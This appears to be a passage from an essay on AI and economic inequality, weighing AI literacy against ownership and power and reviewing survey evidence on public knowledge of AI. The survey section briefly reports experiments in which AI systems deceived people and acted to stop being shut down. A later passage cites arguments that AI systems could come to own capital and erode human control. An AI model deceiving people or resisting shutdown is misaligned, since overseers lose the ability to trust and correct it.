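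Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, found a similar pattern across occupations. Wages fell and employment rose where automation took over the expert parts of a job, and the opposite happened where it took over the simpler parts. So AI could narrow differences in pay by lowering experts' wages, and much of the benefit could go to employers and customers instead of novices.

Gans, one of the three economists who made the argument about judgement, objects to treating this as a drawback. In *wtf is pro worker ai* he points out that education also makes expertise less scarce. People who could read once earned more because few others could, but nobody thinks teaching everyone to read was bad for workers. This is a strong reply for workers as a whole, but less comforting for someone halfway through a career whose skill loses its value in a few years.

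Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) find in the IMF paper *AI Adoption and Inequality* that AI could reduce wage inequality by displacing highly paid workers, which would narrow the gap without making poorer people better off. They also note that these highly paid workers may gain in other ways, because AI could make them more productive and raise the value of what they own.

Most experiments can't show which of these effects will dominate. Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that these experiments give everyone the same task, while people in real jobs do different ones. A junior analyst may write much better reports with AI, but that won't raise her pay if her employer starts using AI to write the reports without her.

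### Catching up late

People can also catch up in using a technology after others have taken much of the gain. Autor notes that working-class living standards in Britain took five decades to start rising after industrial productivity surged. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the 19th century. New and better jobs eventually appeared, but too late for many weavers. Autor thinks that with AI, too, the workers who gain are unlikely to be the ones whose skills lose value.

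Savings from a head start also keep growing after others catch up. Suppose one household starts using AI five years before another and earns an extra $2,000 a year until the second catches up. If it saves all of that at 5 per cent interest, it will be about $11,000 ahead after five years and, with both households earning the same from then on, about $29,000 ahead twenty years later. The gap would be smaller if the first household spent some of the money, as poorer households are more likely to need to.

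## The view that ownership and power matter more than understanding

The arguments so far treat AI mainly as a tool that people use in their work. The economic argument for putting ownership first is that if AI systems and robots come to do the work by themselves, people's incomes will depend less on how well they understand AI than on how much of the machinery they own. The political argument is that companies and governments decide what AI is for, so teaching individuals about it puts the burden on the wrong people.

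### When machines replace workers

The economic argument got wide attention in December 2025 with *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford University, and Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI. The title refers to a 2013 book by the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued that wealth keeps concentrating because rich people save more than others and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will be right once machines can do all the work.

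Capital here means everything productive except labour, such as a barber's chair and scissors. Until now, capital has needed workers. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so as rich people built up capital, each extra unit earned less, while workers earned more because they had better equipment. Trammell and Patel compare this to oases in a desert. One owner who digs a new oasis gets richer, but if all the owners dig until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that together they earn less than before. But robots that need no workers would stay useful however many there were, so their owners' combined income would keep growing.

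Economists measure how easily firms can replace workers with machines by the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). It is roughly 2 if a 10 per cent rise in wages, relative to the cost of equipment, leads firms to use 20 per cent more equipment per worker. In a common model of the economy, it determines how income is divided:

capital income / labour income = c × (K / L)^((σ − 1) / σ)

K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour, and c depends on technology. More capital per worker lowers the labour share if σ is above 1, because the exponent is then positive, and raises it if σ is below 1.

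Suppose workers receive 60 per cent of income and owners 40 per cent, and capital per worker then doubles while technology stays the same. The labour share rises to 75 per cent if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, and falls to about 51 per cent if it is 2.

Most evidence puts today's σ below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) also concludes that σ is no higher than 1 today. So the argument depends on AI raising σ, which has been fairly low for a long time. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) adds that economists still dispute the size of σ and that it may not be stable.

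### Equal knowledge, unequal wealth

Suppose two households know equally much about AI and each earn $50,000 a year in wages. One owns $20,000 in assets and the other $1 million, and both earn a 5 per cent return. Their total incomes are $51,000 and $100,000, so the richer household receives nearly twice as much.

If AI raises returns to 8 per cent and cuts wages by 10 per cent, the poorer household receives $46,600 and the richer one $125,000, or 2.68 times as much. Most of the change comes from the higher returns, since the ratio would have reached 2.52 even if wages had stayed the same. To bring the ratio back to 1.96 through skill alone, the poorer household would have to earn about 38 per cent more in wages than the richer one.

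Trammell and Patel describe a more extreme version for a whole country, using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth. They expect income would be even more unequal than that, because poorer people's wealth is more often in houses than in company shares. They suggest an income Gini of 0.95 as an illustration. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

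Knowledge would bring little advantage in such an economy. AI systems would make the investment decisions, so people with the same amount to spend on advice would get equally good advice. AI would also replace entrepreneurs, whose new fortunes now displace some old ones. People's wealth would depend on how much they owned at the start, how much they saved and how much risk they took. Trammell and Patel still advise anyone who wants a larger share of future wealth to invest early, especially in private AI companies. Understanding AI could help people do that before the change, but those companies are mostly open only to large investors.

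### How far the labour share could fall

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could greatly lower labour's share of income but doubts that the share would reach zero. It would do so only if people were no better suited than machines to any task, or if capital kept growing without limit. Unlimited growth requires each new machine to earn enough to repay its investors, however many machines already exist. Albrecht points out that rapid progress makes this harder because it makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want a 3 per cent return, a new machine must add output worth 33 per cent of its price every year.

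If returns fall below that level, investment only replaces old machines and the labour share stops falling. Albrecht thinks owners might then receive 60, 70 or 80 per cent of income. This argument is a strong objection to the claim that almost everything will belong to the heirs of today's rich. It is a weaker one to the claim that ownership will matter more, because a fall in the labour share from 60 per cent to 20 or 30 would still be a huge change.

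Other critics expect people to keep paying for things only humans can provide, such as live concerts. If machine-made goods became very plentiful while the number of performers stayed the same, people might spend most of their money on the performers. Trammell accepts the logic in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) but expects companies to keep inventing new things to buy. Coca-Cola's original drink had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth now, because other companies created new drinks instead of just copying old ones. He adds that concerts take time, which people may prefer to spend on better machine-made entertainment. He thinks a taste for human work will probably slow the fall in the labour share without stopping it.

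His examples are suggestive, but no existing product has competed with machines that can do everything a person can, and he concedes that he could be wrong. Even if he is, a few star performers might receive most of the money.

The economist Garett Jones went further in a thought experiment that Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) quotes. If machines became so abundant that they were as free as air, the share of income going to their owners would fall to zero. He meant this to expose weak reasoning, not as a forecast. Still, it implies that abundance makes owners rich only if what they own stays scarce enough to have a price.

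### Most people still live on wages

Pay can rise while the labour share falls, as in the earlier example of a country whose income grew by a tenth. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers the labour share when σ is above 1 but lowers wages only when σ is above about 3, so between those values workers get a smaller share but higher pay. In *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), Autor and Kausik use a similar model and data from 12 industrialised countries to argue that a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them.

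In the example of the two households, wages could rise by 10 per cent instead of falling by 10 per cent. If returns were still 8 per cent, the households would receive $56,600 and $135,000. The poorer household would be better off than before, but the ratio between their incomes would still rise, to 2.39.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, models the economy to 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, the economy is 32 per cent larger than it would have been without AI, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. On those figures, workers as a group would earn about as much as they would have without AI, while owners of capital would receive about 80 per cent more.

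In the model, AI would also lower wages in management, professional, sales and office jobs by 11.5 per cent and raise wages in all other jobs by 34 per cent. An electrician would gain whether or not she understands AI, because AI can't do her work. But the model gives everyone in each group the same wage, so it can't show whether an accountant who uses AI well would earn more than one who doesn't. It also leaves out advances in robotics, which could eventually affect the electrician too.

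People who think skill matters can reply that almost half of income would still go to workers in this scenario, and that most households have little other income. In the example of the two households, a skill that raised the poorer household's reduced wages by a tenth would add $4,500 a year, while investing its $20,000 at 11 per cent instead of 8 would add only $600. Albrecht expects training to keep paying off for as long as labour contributes to production.

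It could be a long time before machines can do all human work. Trammell and Patel cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose combined answers gave a 25 per cent chance of this happening by 2058 and a 50 per cent chance by just after 2100. The researchers might give earlier dates now, because they answered before AI agents became useful.

Economists also disagree about who gains in the long run. Korinek and colleagues explain that in standard models, all the eventual gains go to workers, because firms keep building machines until the return on capital falls back to its usual level. Trammell and Patel think this will no longer hold when new machines don't need workers to run them.

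### Choosing what AI is for

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, economists at MIT, argue in their 2023 book Power and Progress that societies can choose the direction of technology. Companies can develop machines that replace workers or machines that give them new and more valuable tasks, depending on taxes, laws, research funding and the beliefs of the people in charge. Higher productivity doesn't automatically raise wages. In medieval England, better mills and farming methods mostly enriched landowners and the Church. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the more widely shared gains of the 20th century partly to technologies that created new jobs and partly to unions and democratic governments that could demand a share for workers.

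If this view is right, a worker's skill with AI matters less than whether she has any say in how her employer uses it. A hospital could use AI to help nurses diagnose patients, as Autor hopes, or to monitor the nurses and cut their numbers. Training the nurses in prompting would not determine which of these the hospital did.

Trammell and Patel call permanently preserving labour's importance "hopeless" because wages in a growing economy eventually rise above the cost of a machine that can do the same work. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year, a robot that could replace her costs $100,000 a year, and wages grow by 2 per cent a year. The robot becomes cheaper after about 35 years, even if robots never improve. Trammell and Korinek make the same argument more cautiously, saying that it would be difficult to steer technology away from this result permanently.

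This is a good argument against permanent steering, but 35 years is most of a working life. Acemoglu and Johnson are concerned with how the gains are shared during such periods, so both pairs could be right. But if the cost of the robots in the example fell quickly, they would arrive much sooner, and steering would be useful for a shorter time.

Power could also decide what happens after full automation. Many economists and political scientists think industrial workers won the vote partly because the economy couldn't run without them. Trammell and Patel believe people could keep political power without that leverage, because they might still be able to cause enough disruption to demand a say. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, disagrees. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, summarises Kulveit's reply as saying that people would lose their share of capital,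 their ability to threaten anyone and then their control of the state. Mowshowitz adds that AI systems capable of doing everything might end up owning the capital themselves. In that case, neither owning shares nor understanding AI would protect people for long.

### AI literacy as a burden on individuals

Some researchers and campaigners object that AI literacy programmes make individuals responsible for problems that companies and governments create. Belshaw's *AGI isn't “coming” – it's already reshaping how young people think* draws on the education researcher Helen Beetham to argue that treating AI literacy as a personal skill hides who builds AI, who pays for it and how they make money. Ian O’Byrne, who writes about digital literacy, similarly argues that calling people "AI-illiterate" can hide bad design, opaque algorithms and pressure from institutions to adopt AI. For example, if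 an employee misreads a confusing chatbot, improving the chatbot may help more than training the employee.

Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* applies the argument to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said earlier restrictions on ChatGPT were a precaution for people with mental health problems but made it worse for the many users who had none. The article argues that this shifts blame from the company that introduced the risks to its users. It compares this with climate change, where campaigns for responsible shopping drew attention away from political action.

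Researchers who study the public understanding of science call a similar assumption the deficit model. It holds that people distrust a science or technology because they lack knowledge, and that they will support it once experts give them the facts. Simis and colleagues (2016) point out that this assumes everyone interprets the facts in the same way. People may instead judge a technology by whether they trust its owners or expect to benefit from it. *Digging for the roots of the deficit model* (Nerlich, 2017) quotes the communication researcher Dietram Scheufele, who objects that the model also ignores what the public could contribute. For example, a nurse may distrust her hospital's scheduling software because it keeps leaving her ward short of staff, a problem its developers may not know about.

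The model has also worked poorly in practice. Boston Review's *The Inflated Promise of Science Education* reports that science education has not reliably increased public support for science, and that surveys in the United States and the United Kingdom found little or no change in scientific literacy despite efforts to raise it. The newsletter The Slow AI argues that AI literacy programmes are repeating the same mistake.

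These findings are evidence against programmes meant to make people like AI. They are much weaker evidence against programmes that teach people to use it, because learning to spot a false citation in a chatbot's answer is useful whatever a person thinks of AI.

Defenders of AI literacy also say that people need knowledge to challenge the powerful. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia, in *We must act on AI literacy to protect public power*, want programmes to cover the social effects of AI as well as the technology. An article in Times Higher Education argues that students should learn that people can question, redesign or reject AI systems. It suggests asking them to find an important question about a system that better data or a better model couldn't answer.

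Knowledge is of limited use without a way to act on it. Stamboliev (2024), in *Proposing a Postcritical AI Literacy*, argues that people who suffer discrimination by AI systems have few tools to deal with it, and that the debate about literacy focuses too much on making algorithms transparent. In the best-known Dutch case, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because its risk-scoring system treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The parents mainly needed the authority to give reasons and hear their appeals. But at least some people outside the government needed to understand the system, because lawyers, journalists and members of parliament had to work out what the authority was doing before they could force it to stop.

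## What the public knows about AI

The three views disagree about how much an understanding of AI is worth, and each depends partly on how much people already understand. In American surveys, almost everyone has heard of AI, about half can say what an AI "hallucination" is, and roughly a quarter choose the right description of how a chatbot produces an answer. Some of these figures may be unreliable, because pollsters often ask people what they think they know, and a few of the answers they mark as correct are outdated or debatable.

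### Hearing about AI

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026, "How much have you heard or read about artificial intelligence (AI)?" *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48 per cent answered "a lot", 48 per cent "a little" and 3 per cent "nothing at all". It describes the first two groups as the 96 per cent who know at least a little about AI, but people can hear or read about it without knowing much.

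In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, 26 per cent of US adults told Pew they had heard a lot about AI and 15 per cent had heard nothing. By June 2025 the shares were 47 and 5 per cent, and they have hardly changed since. The latest comparison isn't exact, because in 2026 Pew stopped opening the question with an explanation that AI learns to do things people do, such as recognising speech. Chatbots are a little less familiar than AI in general. In the 2026 survey 13 per cent had heard nothing about them, down from roughly three in ten in August 2024.

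Exposure to AI has risen similarly fast in other countries. *Generative AI and news report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) reports that, among people surveyed in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, the share who had ever used a chatbot or similar tool rose from 40 to 61 per cent in a year.

People also claim to know of AI executives who don't exist. Harvard's Shorenstein Center asked more than 5,400 people whether they knew who various AI executives were, and included two invented names, Susan Milner and Craig Dalton. Landymore (2026), in *The Average Man Is Such a BSer About AI*, reports that 53 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women claimed to know who they were, while 73 per cent of men claimed to know who OpenAI's Sam Altman was.

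Claims to know the invented executives, Milner and Dalton, allow a rough correction to the share of men who said they knew Altman. If men who had never heard of Altman claimed to know him as often as men claimed to know Milner and Dalton (53%), then the share who really knew him, k, satisfies k + 0.53 × (1 − k) = 0.73, so k is about 0.43. That is 30 points lower than the 73% who claimed to know him. The assumption is crude, since some people may have confused the invented executives with real people of the same name.

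Bluffing probably has little effect on Pew's 96 per cent, because few Americans can have avoided hearing about AI altogether. It has more effect on whether people answer "a lot" or "a little", since each person decides what those words mean.

### What people count as AI

Pew also asked people to name the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 per cent. Another 8 per cent thought of robots or science fiction, 7 per cent of images and videos, and 6 per cent of generative AI or language models. Fewer than 0.5 per cent named AI agents, the systems that many companies now sell as their main product.

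People's sense of what counts as AI is loose enough to change survey results substantially. In Pew's February survey, 51 per cent of adults said they interacted with AI at least once a day. On 7 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how often they used AI tools, and only 18 per cent said every day. YouGov's question listed recommendation systems and voice assistants as examples, so it wasn't narrower than Pew's. A likely reason is that Pew asked about "interacting", which can include reading an AI summary above search results, while "using" suggests deciding to open a tool.

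YouGov mistakenly reported in a heading that more than four in five Americans use AI every day, when it had found that 81 per cent had used AI at some point.

Surveys of public knowledge about AI used to test mainly whether people could recognise it. In an older quiz, Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, better educated and richer Americans were better at spotting AI in daily life. Such quizzes have become less informative as AI has spread into more products, because someone who answers "yes, that uses AI" to everything is now right more often.

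### What LLM stands for

In the same April survey, YouGov told people that tools such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on LLMs and asked, "What does LLM stand for? Please answer without looking it up." Only the 34 per cent who answered "large language model" were right, while 48 per cent weren't sure and the remaining 18 per cent gave a wrong answer.

Of the roughly 180 people who used AI daily, 41 per cent were right. Because the group is so small, its margin of error is around seven points, and its lead over everyone else could be due to chance.

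This is a test of vocabulary, and people can use chatbots without passing it, just as drivers can brake without knowing what ABS stands for. Taylor Lorenz, a technology journalist YouGov invited to comment, made the same objection. The result mostly shows how few people have read anything about chatbots beyond the products' names.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

Given some text, a language model calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability goes to "Paris". The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is finished.

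Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting text. They then train it further on answers that people have written or rated, and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. The finished model has these numbers but no list of facts to consult, although it can repeat some well-known passages word for word. If someone asks when an obscure footballer was born, it may give a wrong year that looks as plausible as the right one.

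The best evidence of how many people know this comes from a survey of 2,301 American adults in August 2025 by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research. Searchlight published the data, and Punya Mishra, an education researcher, analysed the questions about how AI works. The results below are from Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*

| Question | Right answer | Most common wrong answer |
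|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots mainly do? | Write and answer questions in text (86%) | Play video games, or control robots (5% each) |
| How did AI learn to write? | From huge amounts of text (39%) | Programmers wrote down rules (33%) |
| What is it doing when it replies? | Guessing the next words from learned patterns (28%) | Looking up the exact answer in a database (45%) |
| What is a "hallucination"? | The AI makes something up (51%) | The AI creates images in its mind (21%) |

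On the third question, another 21 per cent thought the chatbot followed a script of prewritten replies, and 6 per cent thought a person was typing. Random guessing among the four options would have been right 25 per cent of the time, so 28 per cent is barely better than chance. The answers weren't random, though, because clearly more people chose the database than the person typing.

The shares for Searchlight's four options add up to 100 per cent, so it seems that respondents could not answer "not sure". YouGov offered that answer, and nearly half of its respondents chose it. Many of Searchlight's 45 per cent may therefore have had no view before the survey and picked the option that sounded most like what computers usually do.

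Using chatbots doesn't seem to correct the mistake. Among regular users, 27 per cent chose word prediction and 44 per cent the database, almost the same as everyone else. People who never used chatbots were slightly more likely than users to know what a hallucination was (52 against 49 per cent). A chatbot's reply looks the same however it was produced, so there is little reason to expect people to learn how chatbots work by using them.

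The second question is a little unfair to the public. Another 23 per cent of respondents thought AI learned from people typing in answers to millions of questions. Mishra counts that as wrong, and it is a worse answer than the one about huge amounts of text, but it fairly describes the later stage of training in which people write example answers.

### Is "database" a fair mistake?

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, objected that many people use chatbots to research topics even though the underlying models are "text generators, not search engines" and have no built-in way to judge whether their text is correct. He was commenting on a poll the university published in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University, 2025).

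Chatbots now often search the web before they answer. The marketing agency Nectiv found that ChatGPT searched in 31 per cent of prompts, usually with more than one query (*ChatGPT performs a search in 31% of prompts, new data reveals*, 2025). The figure is only a rough guide, because agencies like Nectiv advise clients on how to appear in search results, and its sample may not match what most people ask. Some company chatbots also look up a customer's order or bank balance in a database. Someone who has watched a chatbot search, list its sources and reply has good reason to think that it looks things up.

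The word "exact" in Searchlight's option is harder to defend. Even after a search, the model writes a new text one token at a time, and it can misread the pages it found or add something they don't contain. By Nectiv's figures, about two-thirds of replies involve no search. People who think the answer comes from a database are therefore partly right about where some information comes from, but wrong to think the answer existed before they asked.

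The answer Searchlight marked as correct can also mislead people. Someone who knows that a chatbot guesses the next word might conclude that it can't do anything difficult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI capabilities as "jagged", because the same systems do well on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks. Knowing that a model predicts words would not help anyone guess which basic tasks it will fail.

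Mishra worries, plausibly, that people who believe in the database will trust chatbots too much. But other surveys suggest that many people expect mistakes however they think chatbots work. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports a representative survey of 1,503 Americans in May 2025, in which 70 per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. In Quinnipiac's poll, 4 per cent thought they could trust information from AI almost all the time, 18 per cent most of the time and 51 per cent only some of the time.

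Those figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly half the public takes a chatbot's answers for verified facts. People also know that databases contain errors. Settling the question would require asking the same people how they think chatbots work and then watching how carefully they check an answer. Respondents to the May 2025 survey disliked general warnings about mistakes and preferred specific advice to check the results.

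### What people think AI can do

To measure whether people's beliefs about what AI can do are accurate, researchers have to decide what is true at the time of the survey. The most detailed recent attempt is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published it.

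For each of 16 abilities, people said whether AI already had it, would have it within some number of years, or would never have it. The pollsters rated 24 per cent of people as high in knowledge (12 to 16 correct answers), 61 per cent as moderate (8 to 11) and 15 per cent as low (7 or fewer).

"Moderate" may overstate what the middle group knew. If the scoring only separated abilities AI has from abilities it lacks, someone guessing at random would get eight items right on average. Out of 100 people guessing this way, about 56 would land in the moderate group, 40 in the low group and 4 in the high group. The public did clearly better, with fewer people in the low group and more in the high group, but a typical respondent may not have done much better than chance.

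Most people knew that AI can recommend films and translate text, and that it doesn't feel genuine emotions and can't run a successful company. Slightly fewer than half gave the right answer on whether AI can deceive people, and fewer still on whether it can act to stop people shutting it down. Experiments have shown both behaviours, but the answers also depend on how people define the words. Someone who thinks deception requires intention, and that software has none, could answer "never" despite knowing about the experiments.

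Heavy use wasn't linked to better answers here either, as people in the high group used AI about as much as adults overall. They didn't rate their own knowledge especially highly, with 45 per cent calling it basic and 35 per cent calling it a working knowledge. In the low group, 35 per cent called their knowledge basic, 24 per cent called it a working knowledge and 13 per cent said they had none.

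The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American research institute, wrote 20 true-or-false questions about AI, and a polling firm put them to 1,547 American adults. DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, reported in *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101* that only 16 per cent passed by answering at least 12 correctly. About 25 per cent would have passed by flipping a coin. Respondents probably did worse than chance because they could also answer "don't know", which earned no marks.

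Two answers that the Allen Institute marked wrong in the quiz would be right today. Of those who took it, 79 per cent believed that AI could write basic software by itself and 64 per cent that it could transcribe conversations as well as a person. Even Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who founded DeepLearning.AI, wasn't sure about some of the questions. He had worked on a system that, in the laboratory, read chest X-rays about as well as radiologists, but he knew that such systems often did worse elsewhere.

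Bryson Gillette's answer key is more than a year old and is probably going out of date in the same way, especially on what agents can do. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), an experiment, is the closest thing to a newer check. It compared what people expected from AI with what happened when they did some tasks, and found that they overestimated how much AI would help with simple ones.

Participants used AI more than they had predicted. Almost nobody said they would ask it for another word for "enjoy", but 54 per cent did when given the task. The difference between predicted and actual use was significant for eight of the twelve easy tasks and three of the twelve difficult ones. If people can't predict their own use, surveys that ask how often they use AI probably undercount small, habitual uses.

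### Tests with checked questions

Pollsters usually write a few questions and report the percentages. Psychologists who build a test also check whether people answer its questions consistently, whether those who do well on it do well on similar tests, and how scores vary across a population. Tests that pass these checks are called validated, and they were rare until recently. Verí cites a review that found 16 AI literacy scales by mid-2024, of which 13 relied on people rating themselves and only three on correct answers.

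The best population figures come from German-speaking adults. Markus and colleagues wrote a 51-question test, cut it to 12 questions and gave the short version to 2,131 people. The median score was 8 out of 12. A score of 4 marks roughly the bottom 15 per cent and a score of 11 roughly the top 15 per cent.

The median of 8 can't be compared with Searchlight's 28 per cent, because test writers choose how hard to make the questions. The norms show where a person stands relative to other German speakers, but not whether they know enough to use AI safely at work. Verí warns that nobody has validated a pass mark for that purpose. A 12-question test is also too short to measure one person precisely, and someone who scored 8 could easily score 6 or 10 on an equally hard version.

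In Israel, Klein-Avraham and colleagues tested 800 adults who use the internet. Their 26 questions cover facts about AI, how to do things with it, and what they call epistemic knowledge, meaning knowledge of how AI produces its claims and how far to believe them. Searchlight also tried to measure this last kind, but with too few questions to give each person a score. People with more epistemic knowledge trusted generative AI less. Because the sample left out people who aren't online, it probably also left out many of those who know least.

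The strongest sign that such tests measure something useful comes from a 20-question test of generative AI that Jin and colleagues built with 355 university students. Verí reports that its scores predicted how well people did on tasks with an AI tool better than their own ratings of their skill with ChatGPT did. However, students aren't typical of the public, and one comparison of this kind involved only 83 people.

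### Rating oneself

Self-ratings are still the usual way to compare countries. In a 2025 Ipsos survey, only half of the Italians who had heard of AI said they truly understood it, placing Italy 29th of 30 countries. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, the study of Italian adults mentioned earlier, cites this result as one reason to study Italy more closely.

A survey that ran from May to August 2025 drew 1,906 Italian-speaking adults, who found it through newspapers, social media and messaging apps and chose to take part. About 69 per cent were graduates, a far higher share than in the Italian population, and 80 per cent had used a chatbot in the past year. Even in this group, 40 per cent named a lack of competence as a key obstacle to using chatbots. This seems to be less of an obstacle for American non-users. In Pew's survey, six in ten of them gave lack of interest as a major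 reason for not using chatbots, and fewer than a third gave not knowing how. The questions and samples differ too much to tell whether Italians know less or are only more willing to admit it.

People's ratings of their own AI knowledge have little to do with their test scores. Verí calculated a pooled correlation of 0.055 between the two. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone who rates their own knowledge above average has about a 52 per cent chance of scoring above average on a test. Even with 0.24, the highest correlation that Zhang and colleagues found among Taiwanese teachers, the chance is only about 58 per cent. Italy's place near the bottom of the Ipsos table could therefore come from modesty or high standards.

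The pooled figure depends heavily on one study. The three correlations behind it were 0.21 among 120 people, 0.04 among 514, and 0.05 among the 2,131 who took the short German test, and the last carries 77 per cent of the weight. Verí also noticed that the significance level published for that study doesn't fit a sample of that size, but would fit if only about half the group had filled in the self-rating. Without that study the pooled correlation is about 0.11, which is still very low but comes from only two small samples.

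Some people judge their own knowledge of AI accurately. Among the Taiwanese teachers who had no training in AI, Zhang and colleagues found a distinct group who rated themselves low and scored low. Training providers could easily find these teachers by asking them how much they know, but would miss people who are confident and score badly.

Self-ratings are the right measure of confidence, which may affect whether someone tries a new tool. In a Pew survey, about one in five adults were extremely or very confident in using chatbots, a slightly larger share were somewhat confident, and about half didn't use them.

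### What the surveys leave out

None of these surveys measures skill in supervising AI agents, and Verí found no complete test of it. Such a test would have to cover, among other things, whether a person gives the agent only the access the task needs, notices when new information has made the plan wrong, and goes back to an earlier working version when something breaks. YouGov came closest by asking how much money people would let an agent spend on shopping without their approval, but this measures a preference rather than a skill. It found that 56 per cent wouldn't let an AI shop for them at all.

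These surveys also don't record which AI people have in mind, so they can't measure the difference Karpathy described between people who know free chatbots and people who know paid agents. One more question about which AI people last used, and when, would be enough to measure it.

Pew has asked about awareness of AI since 2022, but these surveys have asked each question about how chatbots work only once, so the results can't show whether understanding is rising. Countries can't be compared either, because the surveys in Germany, Israel, Italy and Taiwan all asked different questions. Most importantly for the argument about wealth, none of these researchers tested people's knowledge of AI and then followed their pay and savings over the next few years.

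## Whether public caution comes from lack of knowledge

Americans are wary of AI, and most of them know little about how it works. The evidence is mixed on whether they are wary because they are uninformed, as the deficit model would suggest. This explanation fits the fact that AI experts are far more positive about AI than everyone else. It fits less well with surveys of the public, in which people who have heard a lot about AI expect harm almost as often as people who have heard a little.

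### How far experts and the public differ

In 2024 Pew put the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56 per cent of the experts but only 17 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The experts were also more likely to expect a positive effect on medical care (84 per cent against 44) and schools (61 against 24), according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026).

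Pew's experts were US-based authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024 who confirmed that their work related to AI. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as research, so the experts could include ethicists but not engineers who never gave talks. Pew didn't weight the answers, because nobody has reliable figures on who works in the field. The 56 per cent therefore applies to the people who replied, and AI specialists as a whole may differ.

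The experts also disagreed among themselves. Sixty-three per cent of the men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36 per cent of the women. Pew Research Center found similar gaps on particular subjects, such as the environment, where 43 per cent of male experts and 18 per cent of female experts were positive. All the experts work on AI, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the women's doubts. Views also differed by employer, with six in ten university experts having little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of experts at private companies.

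Experts and the public were similarly concerned about several dangers. About two-thirds of each group were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55 per cent of each about biased decisions. Majorities of both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a newer comparison, from a panel regularly surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction. The panel's experts are AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The panel also includes "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, most of whom are not AI specialists. In April and May 2026, 57.5 per cent of the experts, 69.8 per cent of the superforecasters and 42 per cent of the public expected AI's effect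 on the country over 20 years to be positive.

The experts' figure is almost the same as Pew's, but the public's is more than twice as high. This probably reflects who was on the panel more than a change in opinion, because its public members are largely people who had been especially engaged in earlier research. The superforecasters' answers suggest that people can be optimistic about AI without working on it. They differed from both other groups on one question, whether AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. About two-thirds of the experts and of the public expected this, compared with half of the superforecasters.

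### Do better informed people worry less?

Most online polls recruit people who sign up to take surveys, which can badly distort the results. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Max Roser (2026), founder of the research site Our World in Data, therefore compared only surveys that had recruited Americans at random. He found five, all from 2026, and in each one more people were negative about AI than positive.

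The wording of the question affected the size of concern's lead over optimism. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37 per cent did, while 52 per cent were more concerned than excited and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55 per cent said harm and 34 per cent said good.

Concern about AI grew over the same years that people became more familiar with it. In 2021, when Pew first asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI, about twice as many said concerned as excited. By June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one, even though far more people had heard a lot about AI and tried a chatbot. The 2021 question was worded slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change. But some of what people heard about AI in those years was bad news.

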